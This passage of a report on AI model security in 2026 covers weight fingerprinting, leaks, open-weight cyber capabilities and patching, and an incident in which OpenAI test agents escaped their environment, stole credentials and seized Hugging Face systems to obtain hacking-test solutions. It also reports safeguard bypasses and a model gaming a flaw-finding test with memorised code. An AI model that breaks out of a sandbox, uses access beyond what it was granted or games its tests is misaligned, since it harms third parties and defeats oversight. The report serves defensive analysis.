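But a thief can easily defeat this version of the test by shuffling the hidden units after training, which destroys the evidence without changing the model's answers. The researchers therefore devised a second test that first works out which units in the two models correspond. It no longer gives exact probabilities, but it still separated related from unrelated models, even when the researchers retrained whole layers from scratch to imitate a determined thief.

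### How well fingerprints last

Methods that compare two models' weights tend to miss common descent when one model has been heavily changed. Methods that compare the models' internal activity tolerate heavier changes but often wrongly match unrelated models, because models trained on similar text come to process it in similar ways. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents TrFP, a method intended to avoid both problems. It feeds 200 short texts to each model and records how strongly each layer changes the model's internal state, how this change differs from the previous layer's, and how far the state has moved from its starting point. It then compares the two models' measurements and treats a similarity score of 0.5 or more as a sign of common descent.

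| What the method compares | Llama 2 and a version with about 700 billion more tokens of training | Llama 2 and a version cut from 7 to 1.3 billion weights, then retrained | Average for unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, directly (PCS) | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Combinations of weights that survive shuffling (ICS) | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Activity at one layer (REEF) | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
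| Change from layer to layer (TrFP) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.25 |

Across 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models, TrFP made no mistakes, while REEF misclassified every unrelated pair as related. Tang and colleagues also let an attacker who knew the method retrain a model to evade it. The attacker succeeded on his own test texts, but the score on the owner's secret texts stayed above 0.5, and stronger attempts damaged the model. The attack ran for only 1,000 training steps on two fairly small models, so a thief who trained for longer might do better. The researchers say they still need to test stronger attacks.

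*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about accusations. It compared 32 models by the words they tended to produce in response to 250 factual prompts. Models that separate teams had trained on identical data had an average similarity score of 0.48, higher than the 0.39 for models that shared a base. After a correction for vocabulary, the two figures were nearly equal. A high similarity score can therefore mean that two developers used the same data, and a court should want to know which kind of test produced it.

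Most of these methods require a copy of the suspect model, or at least access to its inner workings, and a company selling a service built on stolen weights will not volunteer either. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to craft prompts that make a base model and its descendants respond in the same peculiar way. In tests on five base models and about 700 altered versions, the method had a high detection rate and almost no false alarms. It is more useful against such a company because an investigator can send prompts to a model without having a copy of it.

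These methods help only when there is a suspect. If someone runs a leaked model on his own machine, investigators have nothing to examine, and the fingerprint doesn't send a signal when he uses it. Even a perfect match doesn't stop the copy from working. It shows where a model came from, which is useful in a lawsuit, and it could help a hosting site recognise a banned model that has been renamed. Each TrFP fingerprint takes up less than a third of a megabyte, so a site could store one for every model it wanted to exclude. But this would only help the site enforce takedowns more thoroughly.

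### Cloud companies, warnings and the law

Checks on cloud customers could do more to prevent the use of large stolen models than small ones. A model the size of LLaMA can run without a rented data centre, but the largest models need racks of expensive chips, which many thieves would have to rent. A cloud company could verify who is renting that much hardware and turn away customers with false identities. It would find it harder to tell what an approved customer was running without looking into private work, and it could not stop a government or large company with its own chips. The checks also become less useful as developers shrink models and hardware gets cheaper, so at best they would delay misuse.

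A developer can warn likely targets without finding the thief. The NSA's warning to Microsoft worked because there was a particular flaw to fix. A general-purpose model has no single target, but its developer still has the original and can find out what an attacker could do with it. The developer can then let defenders use the model first. Mozilla, for example, used a preview of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). If somebody steals a model that is good at finding software flaws, giving defenders access is probably the most valuable thing the developer can do, and it has to begin before anyone knows whether the thief will attack.

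Legal action is most useful against people and companies with something to lose. The Google memo argued that companies had to respect LLaMA's licence, while individuals could experiment freely because suing them all was impractical. A developer can sue a rival that builds a product on stolen weights, or a customer whose employee leaks them, and prosecutors may be able to charge a thief they can identify. Such cases may discourage future leaks, but they won't retrieve the weights and are unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service.

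### Meta opens up, then closes again

In July 2023 Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download, and allowed most businesses to use them. The leak may have influenced this decision, but Meta also had a commercial reason. The Google memo called Meta "the one clear winner" of the leak because many outsiders were improving its model for free. The senators had also noted that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models important to the company's business.

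Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported that Meta released Muse Spark that April as a closed model, contrary to its earlier strategy. The leaked LLaMA weights remain in circulation, but Meta was still able to withhold the weights of a newer and stronger model.

### Thieves who don't post the file

LLaMA and miqu became public because somebody wanted to share them. Stopping a government from stealing a model for its own use is much harder than vetting researchers. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a scale of five security levels for model weights. The first level should stop amateurs, and the third should stop criminal gangs and most disloyal employees. The fifth should withstand the most capable states when they make the theft a top priority. RAND's researchers judged that no company could yet reach the fifth level and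 that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

A year after Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed theft of a leading model's weights, none seems to have come to light. This is only mildly reassuring, because the victim of a successful theft would not notice it. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA publicly accused six Chinese companies of a different kind of copying, large-scale distillation of American models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models they copied.

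The test that tied miqu to Llama 2 would not detect distillation. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent because its weights began from different random numbers. The developer's best chance is to notice the copying in its own service's logs while it is happening.

### When only access leaks

Anthropic had such logs for Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release widely because of its skill at finding software flaws. In April 2026 it offered the model to about 40 companies. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it too. They gained access on the day of the announcement, with help from a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. The group used Mythos regularly but not for cyberattacks, according to Bloomberg, which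 relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter.

Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. Its wording suggests that somebody else told it about the problem, though it may already have had suspicions. The group reportedly still had access when the story appeared, up to three weeks after it got in, which is a poor result for a model under such tight restrictions. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, said that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also said that China must already have got in, but his only evidence was that amateurs had managed it.

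Still, Anthropic was in a far better position than Meta had been. There was no report that the group had obtained the weights. Anthropic could, without the group's cooperation, close the accounts, shut off the contractor's connection and read any records it had of the group's requests. But it could not take back answers the group had already received. If Mythos had found a serious flaw for them, they would still know about it, and the only remedy would be to get it fixed.

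## Mythos and the open models that followed

Anthropic has never released the weights of Mythos Preview, so nobody else has been able to run the model on their own machines. A few outsiders got into the service, but the restriction still gave selected defenders a head start. This is the fullest test of whether defenders can use a delay to prepare. The value of the head start depends on how soon anyone could download a comparable model and how many flaws defenders had fixed by then.

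### From Mythos to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, under which about 50 partners used the model to look for flaws in their own software. Older models could already find flaws. Working with Mozilla, Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 in Firefox in two weeks. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to also turn flaws into exploits and join them into complete attacks. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of a flaw, for example to run an attacker's commands on somebody else's computer.

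Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Six days later, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI models were months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release its weights by 27 July.

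On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime.

Two weeks is very little time to prepare. Maintainers took about that long to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so if a partner found one on the first day, the fix might have been ready only when the weights came out, and users would still have had to install it. The reporters Baptista and Chen describe three safeguards, which are screening of risky requests, monitoring, and training to reject malicious tasks. People who download the model can remove all three, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what they did with the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and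 the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple methods to get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further on a larger and more varied set of practice tasks. Toner had acknowledged that a new technique might suddenly improve models already in circulation, and in this case two months of extra work more than doubled the model's score for building exploits.

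The score comes from ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measures how far the model gets towards a full exploit for each. AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Mythos Preview. CAISI and AISI together tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and Z.ai tested its own GLM-5.3, so small differences between the scores mean little.

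| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after Mythos Preview | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to selected defenders | 0 | 57% |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2 | 70 | 24% |
| 27 July | Moonshot's deadline for publishing Kimi K3 | 111 | 32% |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 129 | 54% |
| About 28 August | Z.ai's two-week delay ends | 143 | |

### Measuring the gap in months

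Testers measure the gap in months by finding a closed model that scores about the same as an open one and counting back to its release. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this for GLM-5.2 with 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or working out what an unfamiliar program does. Eighteen tasks suit a technical person with no security training, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models from four months earlier.

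AISI also tests models on simulated company networks, where the attacker starts with access. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI gives the networks less weight because it has only a few of them, and because a model may get stuck either because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

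Open models were also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On short tasks that both models in the comparison always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 network runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but the extra runs wouldn't help if the model got stuck at the same step every time.

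CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used a different method and also matched the model with Opus 4.6. The method combines the results of several tests on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, enough to raise a 50% chance to 91%. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks, which can look like ordinary security work.

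The two institutes published their first results for Kimi K3 on 23 July. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, seven attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. On ExploitBench, however, Kimi K3 never ran code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 flaws. The leading models did so on an average of 20.

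In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, by then the best open model on cyber tasks, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). Epoch AI's index combines many cyber tests, most of them about building exploits, and adjusts for tests on which the best models can no longer improve.

AISI and Epoch AI measured different open models with different tests, so these figures don't show that the gap narrowed by July and then widened by October. A gap in months also doesn't show how far apart two models are in ability. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short tasks because it matched models released in February, but it was far weaker than Mythos Preview, which was only ten weeks older. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits,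 with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. AISI warned that its result couldn't predict whether later open models would match the jump that leading models made in April.

The tests may also understate what open models can do. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of them, but a determined attacker would. Kimi K3's overall rating rests on ExploitBench alone because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. An index like Epoch AI's can make a model look months behind even if it has nearly caught up in the one skill an attacker needs. However, the tests can also overstate the threat, because AISI's simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Real companies should be harder to attack.

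Code that a model remembers from training can also inflate its results. The security company Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models do the same.

### Had an equal of Mythos arrived?

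Fasano and colleagues wrote on 29 September that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The evidence on exploits mostly supports this. GLM-5.3 scored only three percentage points below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites a comparison in which GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Z.ai also advertised a narrow win over the newer Mythos 5 on the CyberGym test, but this is weak evidence because Epoch AI thinks the best models are already close to the maximum score.

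GLM-5.3 looks weaker than Mythos Preview at long attacks. Irregular tested it on 13 scenarios that each required carrying an attack through several dependent stages. It completed three of them at least once, so its average success rate was at most 23%. Mythos Preview scored 29% on Irregular's test in the spring, though the scenarios may have changed since. GLM-5.3 also ranks somewhat below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, if Epoch counted its six to seven months back from August.

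The head start in building exploits lasted a little under five months, and the head start in complete attacks on networks probably lasted longer. The restriction could have kept these capabilities from most attackers for the same periods. The head start in exploits was shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured in 2025, so a planner who relied on that range in April would have expected more time than defenders got.

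### From finding to fixing

During those months Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the number of findings that had reached each stage.

| Stage | Number by 22 May |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Mythos Preview found | 23,019 |
| Possible flaws that it rated high or critical | 6,202 |
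| High or critical candidates that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked candidates that were real flaws | 1,587 |
| Checked candidates that were real and high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported high or critical flaws with a patch | 75 |

The headline figure of 23,019 counts every possible flaw the model flagged, confirmed or not. People had checked 28% of the candidates that the model rated as serious. Of these, 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them. The 530 reported flaws include some that Anthropic passed on unchecked at the maintainers' request, and their severity was still the model's estimate.

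Only 14% of the reported serious flaws had a patch, partly because Glasswing was only six weeks old. By convention, finders keep a flaw private for 90 days so that maintainers can repair it. Anthropic also thought it had overlooked some patches that maintainers released without an announcement. But it accepted that too few people were available to fix the flaws. Maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down so they had more time to write patches.

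Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the total had risen to 26,153 findings by September. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, and went through Anthropic's public ledger of disclosures. Of its 2,736 entries, 202 were marked as fixed, 2,096 as reported but not confirmed as fixed, 191 as not yet reported, 245 as withdrawn and 2 as duplicates. Anthropic's dashboard, however, put the number fixed at 421. Garrity could not reconcile the two figures and suspected that Anthropic had left much of the ledger to AI without enough review.

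Garrity emphasises that only 0.8% of Anthropic's 26,153 findings had fixes, but this understates maintainers' progress, because most of the findings were unconfirmed and had not been reported to them. Of the about 2,545 findings that had reached a maintainer, 8% had a fix according to the ledger, or 17% according to the dashboard. Even the higher figure is discouraging, because at their average pace over the first five months, maintainers would need nearly two years to clear the flaws already reported. The ledger's figure implies more than four years. Maintainers may well get faster, since reporting started slowly, but Anthropic also had more than 20,000 findings still to check or pass on.

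VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, so it benefits when people think a raw list of findings isn't enough. But the ledger supports some of Garrity's complaints. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. In 18 cases, the maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. A long queue makes this more likely and gives attackers time to find the same flaws independently.

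These counts exclude the work Glasswing's partners did on their own software. Together, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by late May. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times its usual number of patches. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, so their overall progress can't be compared with the open-source backlog.

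### What Mozilla did differently

Mozilla kept up with its findings, making 423 security fixes in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. These included the 271 Firefox flaws that it fixed with the help of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. The 271 fixes can't be counted as prevented attacks, because Mozilla doesn't build exploits to check whether a flaw is usable, and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get through the browser's layers of defence.

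After Mozilla fixed the flaws that Anthropic sent it in February, it built a system that set an AI model to search particular files, made the model prove each flaw with a test, removed duplicates and passed the rest to engineers. Mozilla first ran the system with Opus 4.6, and when Mythos Preview became available, it only had to swap the model. More than 100 people contributed code. A volunteer who maintains an open-source library in the evenings has no such team and may not be able to test one proposed fix properly, let alone hundreds.

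Firms that own their code seem to have a general advantage here. Anthropic's customers used Opus 4.7, a commercially available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to customers fixing their own software.

A longer restriction would therefore have helped some defenders much more than others. Mozilla could have used each extra week to fix bugs, but most open-source maintainers would only have received more reports. Paying people to check findings and write patches would probably have helped those maintainers more than another month of delay. Anthropic partnered with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project, to help maintainers process reports, but the partnership came weeks after the scanning had begun.

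### Did the restricted model make the difference?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Schneier calls Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". He complains that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures while withholding the details. He also says it is simply untrue that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws.

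The complaint about secrecy is only partly fair. Publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, and Anthropic was following the usual 90-day convention. But this doesn't excuse a ledger and a dashboard that show different totals for fixed flaws, because outsiders need reliable totals to judge whether the programme worked.

Epoch AI's review gives Schneier some support on finding flaws. The number of serious flaws publicly recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above in May. The model could have caused this, or the money could have, since Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools. Of the five findings Mythos Preview gave them, one was a real but minor security flaw. Their lead maintainer saw no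 sign that it found problems better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. That would be very useful when human attention is scarce, although Garrity's severity figures suggest there is plenty of room for improvement.

If Schneier is right, many organisations could have found the same flaws in early 2026 with models they could already buy, and the flaws were found because of the money and attention that came with Glasswing. Anthropic still had a reason not to release Mythos Preview to everyone. The model's clearest advance was in building exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do, and the restriction delayed the spread of that ability.

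### When a fix helps the attacker

A security fix closes a flaw for people who install it, but it also shows everyone else where the flaw was. Attackers can then exploit the flaw against people who haven't updated. In the past, developing such an attack took scarce expertise and often several weeks, which gave users some time to update. In a 2020 analysis, the security firm Mandiant found that 16 of 25 such flaws took a month or more to exploit.

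Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much of that time remains. They gave 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine to Mythos Preview, which produced working exploits for eight. It produced the first in just under an hour, from a fix that Mozilla had made public 18 days before releasing the version of Firefox that contained it. Mythos Preview also produced exploits for eight of 21 fixes for the core of Windows, at an average cost of about $2,000. Each of these gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

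The Firefox tests ran against the JavaScript engine alone, so these exploits would not by themselves have taken over a user's computer. A real attacker also has to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The researchers work for Anthropic, which benefits from a reputation for powerful models. But on 29 October Epoch AI reported a similar result with GLM-5.3, which Anthropic doesn't control. According to Epoch AI, the model took Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone who can afford to run GLM-5.3 can download it and try the same thing.

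This makes a patch gap more dangerous. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind EternalBlue, and much of the NHS still hadn't installed it. On Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, a fix typically takes seven days to reach 90% of a company's enrolled devices, and a forced restart comes only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues think that is already too slow, and hospital scanners and factory controls take far longer. Glasswing makes the problem worse for anyone who updates slowly, because each of the hundreds of extra fixes also gives attackers a clue to the flaw it repairs. Leaving the flaws open would still be worse, now that downloadable models can help find them.

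Blanco, citing the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, reports that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert considers this a point against banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is somewhat reassuring, since WannaCry came only 28 days after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. But investigators can't tell from an exploit which model wrote it, and careful attackers might still be preparing.

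In *a year to fix security*, the developer jyn argues that AI can now find and fix flaws fast enough, and that the remaining difficulty is getting the fixes onto people's machines. Mozilla now releases small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. Software makers can also change a program's design so that a whole family of attacks fails, which protects users even from undiscovered flaws. Mozilla did this after outside researchers found several ways to break out of the part of Firefox that handles web pages. When it later checked the records of its AI searches, it found that the models had tried that route many times and failed.

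## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their test environment and entered the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The models were working as agents, using computers over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI wanted to measure how well they could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally block such work. Hugging Face knew nothing about the test and had to deal with the agents like any other intruder. It shut them out after about two and a half days. OpenAI had received its first warnings weeks earlier and let the testing continue.

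### Two sets of alarms

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent reach the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue | |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal service | |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs | |
| 11 July | | Agents enter production systems |
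| 13 July | | The security team cuts off the agents' network access |
| 16 July | | The company publishes a notice |
| 19 July | A new alert leads staff to stop the tests | |
| 20 July | Staff link their agents to the intrusion | The company confirms matching evidence |
| 21 July | The company says publicly that its models were responsible | |

Hugging Face collects signals from its security tools and uses a language model to separate the worrying ones from the daily noise. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a combination of these signals revealed the break-in. Hugging Face published a fuller, less flattering technical report on 27 July. According to noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the report says that several tools picked up the attack while it was running, but nobody connected their signals or raised their priority in time.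 The agents got in on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

Once Hugging Face's staff understood what was happening, they followed good practice for responding to an intrusion. They closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, cancelled stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. They also called in outside investigators and told the police.

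OpenAI's alarms went off earlier but achieved less. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the 27 June alert to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, the responders knew which test was responsible and decided not to stop it. OpenAI's technical report adds that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't understand the significance of the message board, although another team had seen an agent using it in May.

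Even the alert of 19 July concerned something else, an attack by agents on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face two days earlier, but only as a customer worried about its data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its evidence. Until then, Hugging Face had not known which model was behind the attack. Its notice had suggested either a commercial model tricked into misbehaving or an open-weight model without restrictions, and both guesses were wrong. The attribution took only four days from the public notice because OpenAI had records and was willing to share them.

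### Reading 17,000 actions

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* counts 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, starting with preparations outside the company's systems. On 11 July the agents took 7,677 actions, or about one every 11 seconds. Investigators had language models read the whole log, build a timeline, list the credentials the agents touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. Much of the traffic was encoded, and a simple search of the logs turned up only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators eventually found.

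The investigators were also lucky to have the evidence they did. According to a passage of the technical report quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the record of the agents' actions came from the agents' own logs, which investigators recovered from a rented computing environment. A criminal who expected an investigation would try to wipe such logs, so the next victim may have much less evidence.

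Hugging Face first tried commercial models for the analysis, which according to noze included Claude Opus and Fable. Investigators had to paste in large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

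Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It says it is not arguing against safety filters on commercial models. Its business depends on open models, so it has a reason to favour this advice, but the refusals were a real drawback of prevention, and they came when a delay could do the victim the most harm. A commercial provider could reduce such refusals by vetting security teams in advance and giving them less restricted access. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme only after the attack. A vetted team would still have to send its attack data to the provider, which some victims won't want to do.

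### What the agents took

On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that the agents had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but was still checking whether they had taken data belonging to customers or partners. According to noze, the report of 27 July concluded that they had not. It confirmed that the agents had accessed five datasets containing what they were looking for, solutions to hacking tests. They had also read an internal database, but network records ruled out bulk copying. The company found no tampering with the models and software that its users download.

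OpenAI's report suggests the loss was somewhat larger. The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one, where strangers could have read them.

No outside investigator has confirmed the full extent of the loss. The AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but it dealt with the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the groups to look only at 7 to 13 July. Those dates leave out the warnings in May and June, when OpenAI had its best chances to stop the agents.

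### Against ordinary practice

Security engineers often "assume breach", which means they design a network as though an intruder will get in or already has. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that OpenAI ignored this principle. Web browsers, for instance, have further defences in case hostile code escapes its enclosure, while OpenAI's isolated agents could all reach one shared service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI replies, in effect, that it had several layers of protection and that the agents got through by finding unknown flaws. Horatau's argument is stronger, because the principle is meant for unknown flaws, and staff needed no new technology to act on the June alert.

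Current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same assumption. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) calls another incident "inevitable" and organises incident response under six functions, the first three for preparation and the other three for dealing with the incident itself.

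1. Govern: set the policy and decide who may do what in an emergency, including who may shut down an important service. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can restart it.

2. Identify: know the organisation's systems and their risks. Hugging Face had overlooked a shared account with far more privileges than it needed, and it gave the agents control of several groups of machines at once.

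3. Protect: put safeguards in place. These include separating systems so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the rest.

4. Detect: find possible attacks and analyse them. Both companies' tools produced signals in time to be useful, and both companies were slow to see what the signals meant.

5. Respond: limit the damage, remove the intruder and tell those affected. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and told the public three days later.

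6. Recover: restore systems and data. Hugging Face rebuilt the machines that the agents had controlled and checked that its published software was clean.

The previous edition, from 2012, treated response as a separate job for a specialist team, usually finished in a day or two. Nelson and colleagues say recovery now often takes weeks or months, so staff should share lessons as soon as they learn them. At OpenAI, what one team saw in May would have been useful to the people investigating in July.

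Hugging Face still detected the intrusion quickly by industry standards. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on the security firm's investigations of attacks in 2025, puts the median dwell time, from break-in to discovery, at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, heard from outsiders in 34% (down from 43%), and heard from the attackers in 14%, typically through a ransom demand. Discovery took about nine days when victims found the intrusion themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and 25 days when outsiders told them, according to longform.social. For espionage, the median was 122 days.

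Agents also gained administrator access to an internal service on OpenAI's own network on 26 June. Responders recognised this nine days later, on 5 July.

### Where speed hurts defenders

A two-and-a-half-day intrusion would count as a success for the defenders in Mandiant's statistics, but the agents had enough time to find what they wanted and begin covering their tracks. A short dwell time is only reassuring if the attacker needs longer than that to do serious damage. At the agents' pace on 11 July, an intruder who went undetected for the usual nine days could carry out about 69,000 actions.

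The biggest problem is the delay between the first alert and the decision to cut the intruder off. Software can raise an alert in seconds, but a person may need an hour to understand it, and may not read a weekend alert until Monday. Even without AI agents, criminals were leaving defenders less time to respond. Mandiant found that one gang typically passed its access to another 22 seconds after breaking in, compared with more than eight hours in 2022, and it advises treating minor alerts as signs of a larger attack. Following that advice everywhere would overwhelm staff with false alarms, so they need software that can combine weak signals and, for the most serious ones, disconnect a machine without waiting for permission.

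Preparation is also harder, because agents can try thousands of small possibilities in a night and easily find a badly configured account that a human intruder might have missed. Investigation is harder for people too, though Hugging Face largely solved this by using AI itself. Rebuilding machines and informing the public depend much less on the attacker's speed, provided the attacker is gone.

### What OpenAI monitors now

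Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and another model can read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. OpenAI already monitored reasoning this way in many training runs and in most internal use of its coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the intrusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI is also adding sensors on individual machines, tripwires to expose intruders, and a way to halt every test of a given kind at once.

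OpenAI aims to send each notification within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a problem, and the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. If both steps took the full time, agents working at the pace of 11 July could complete about 320 actions before anyone stopped them. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger an automatic shutdown.

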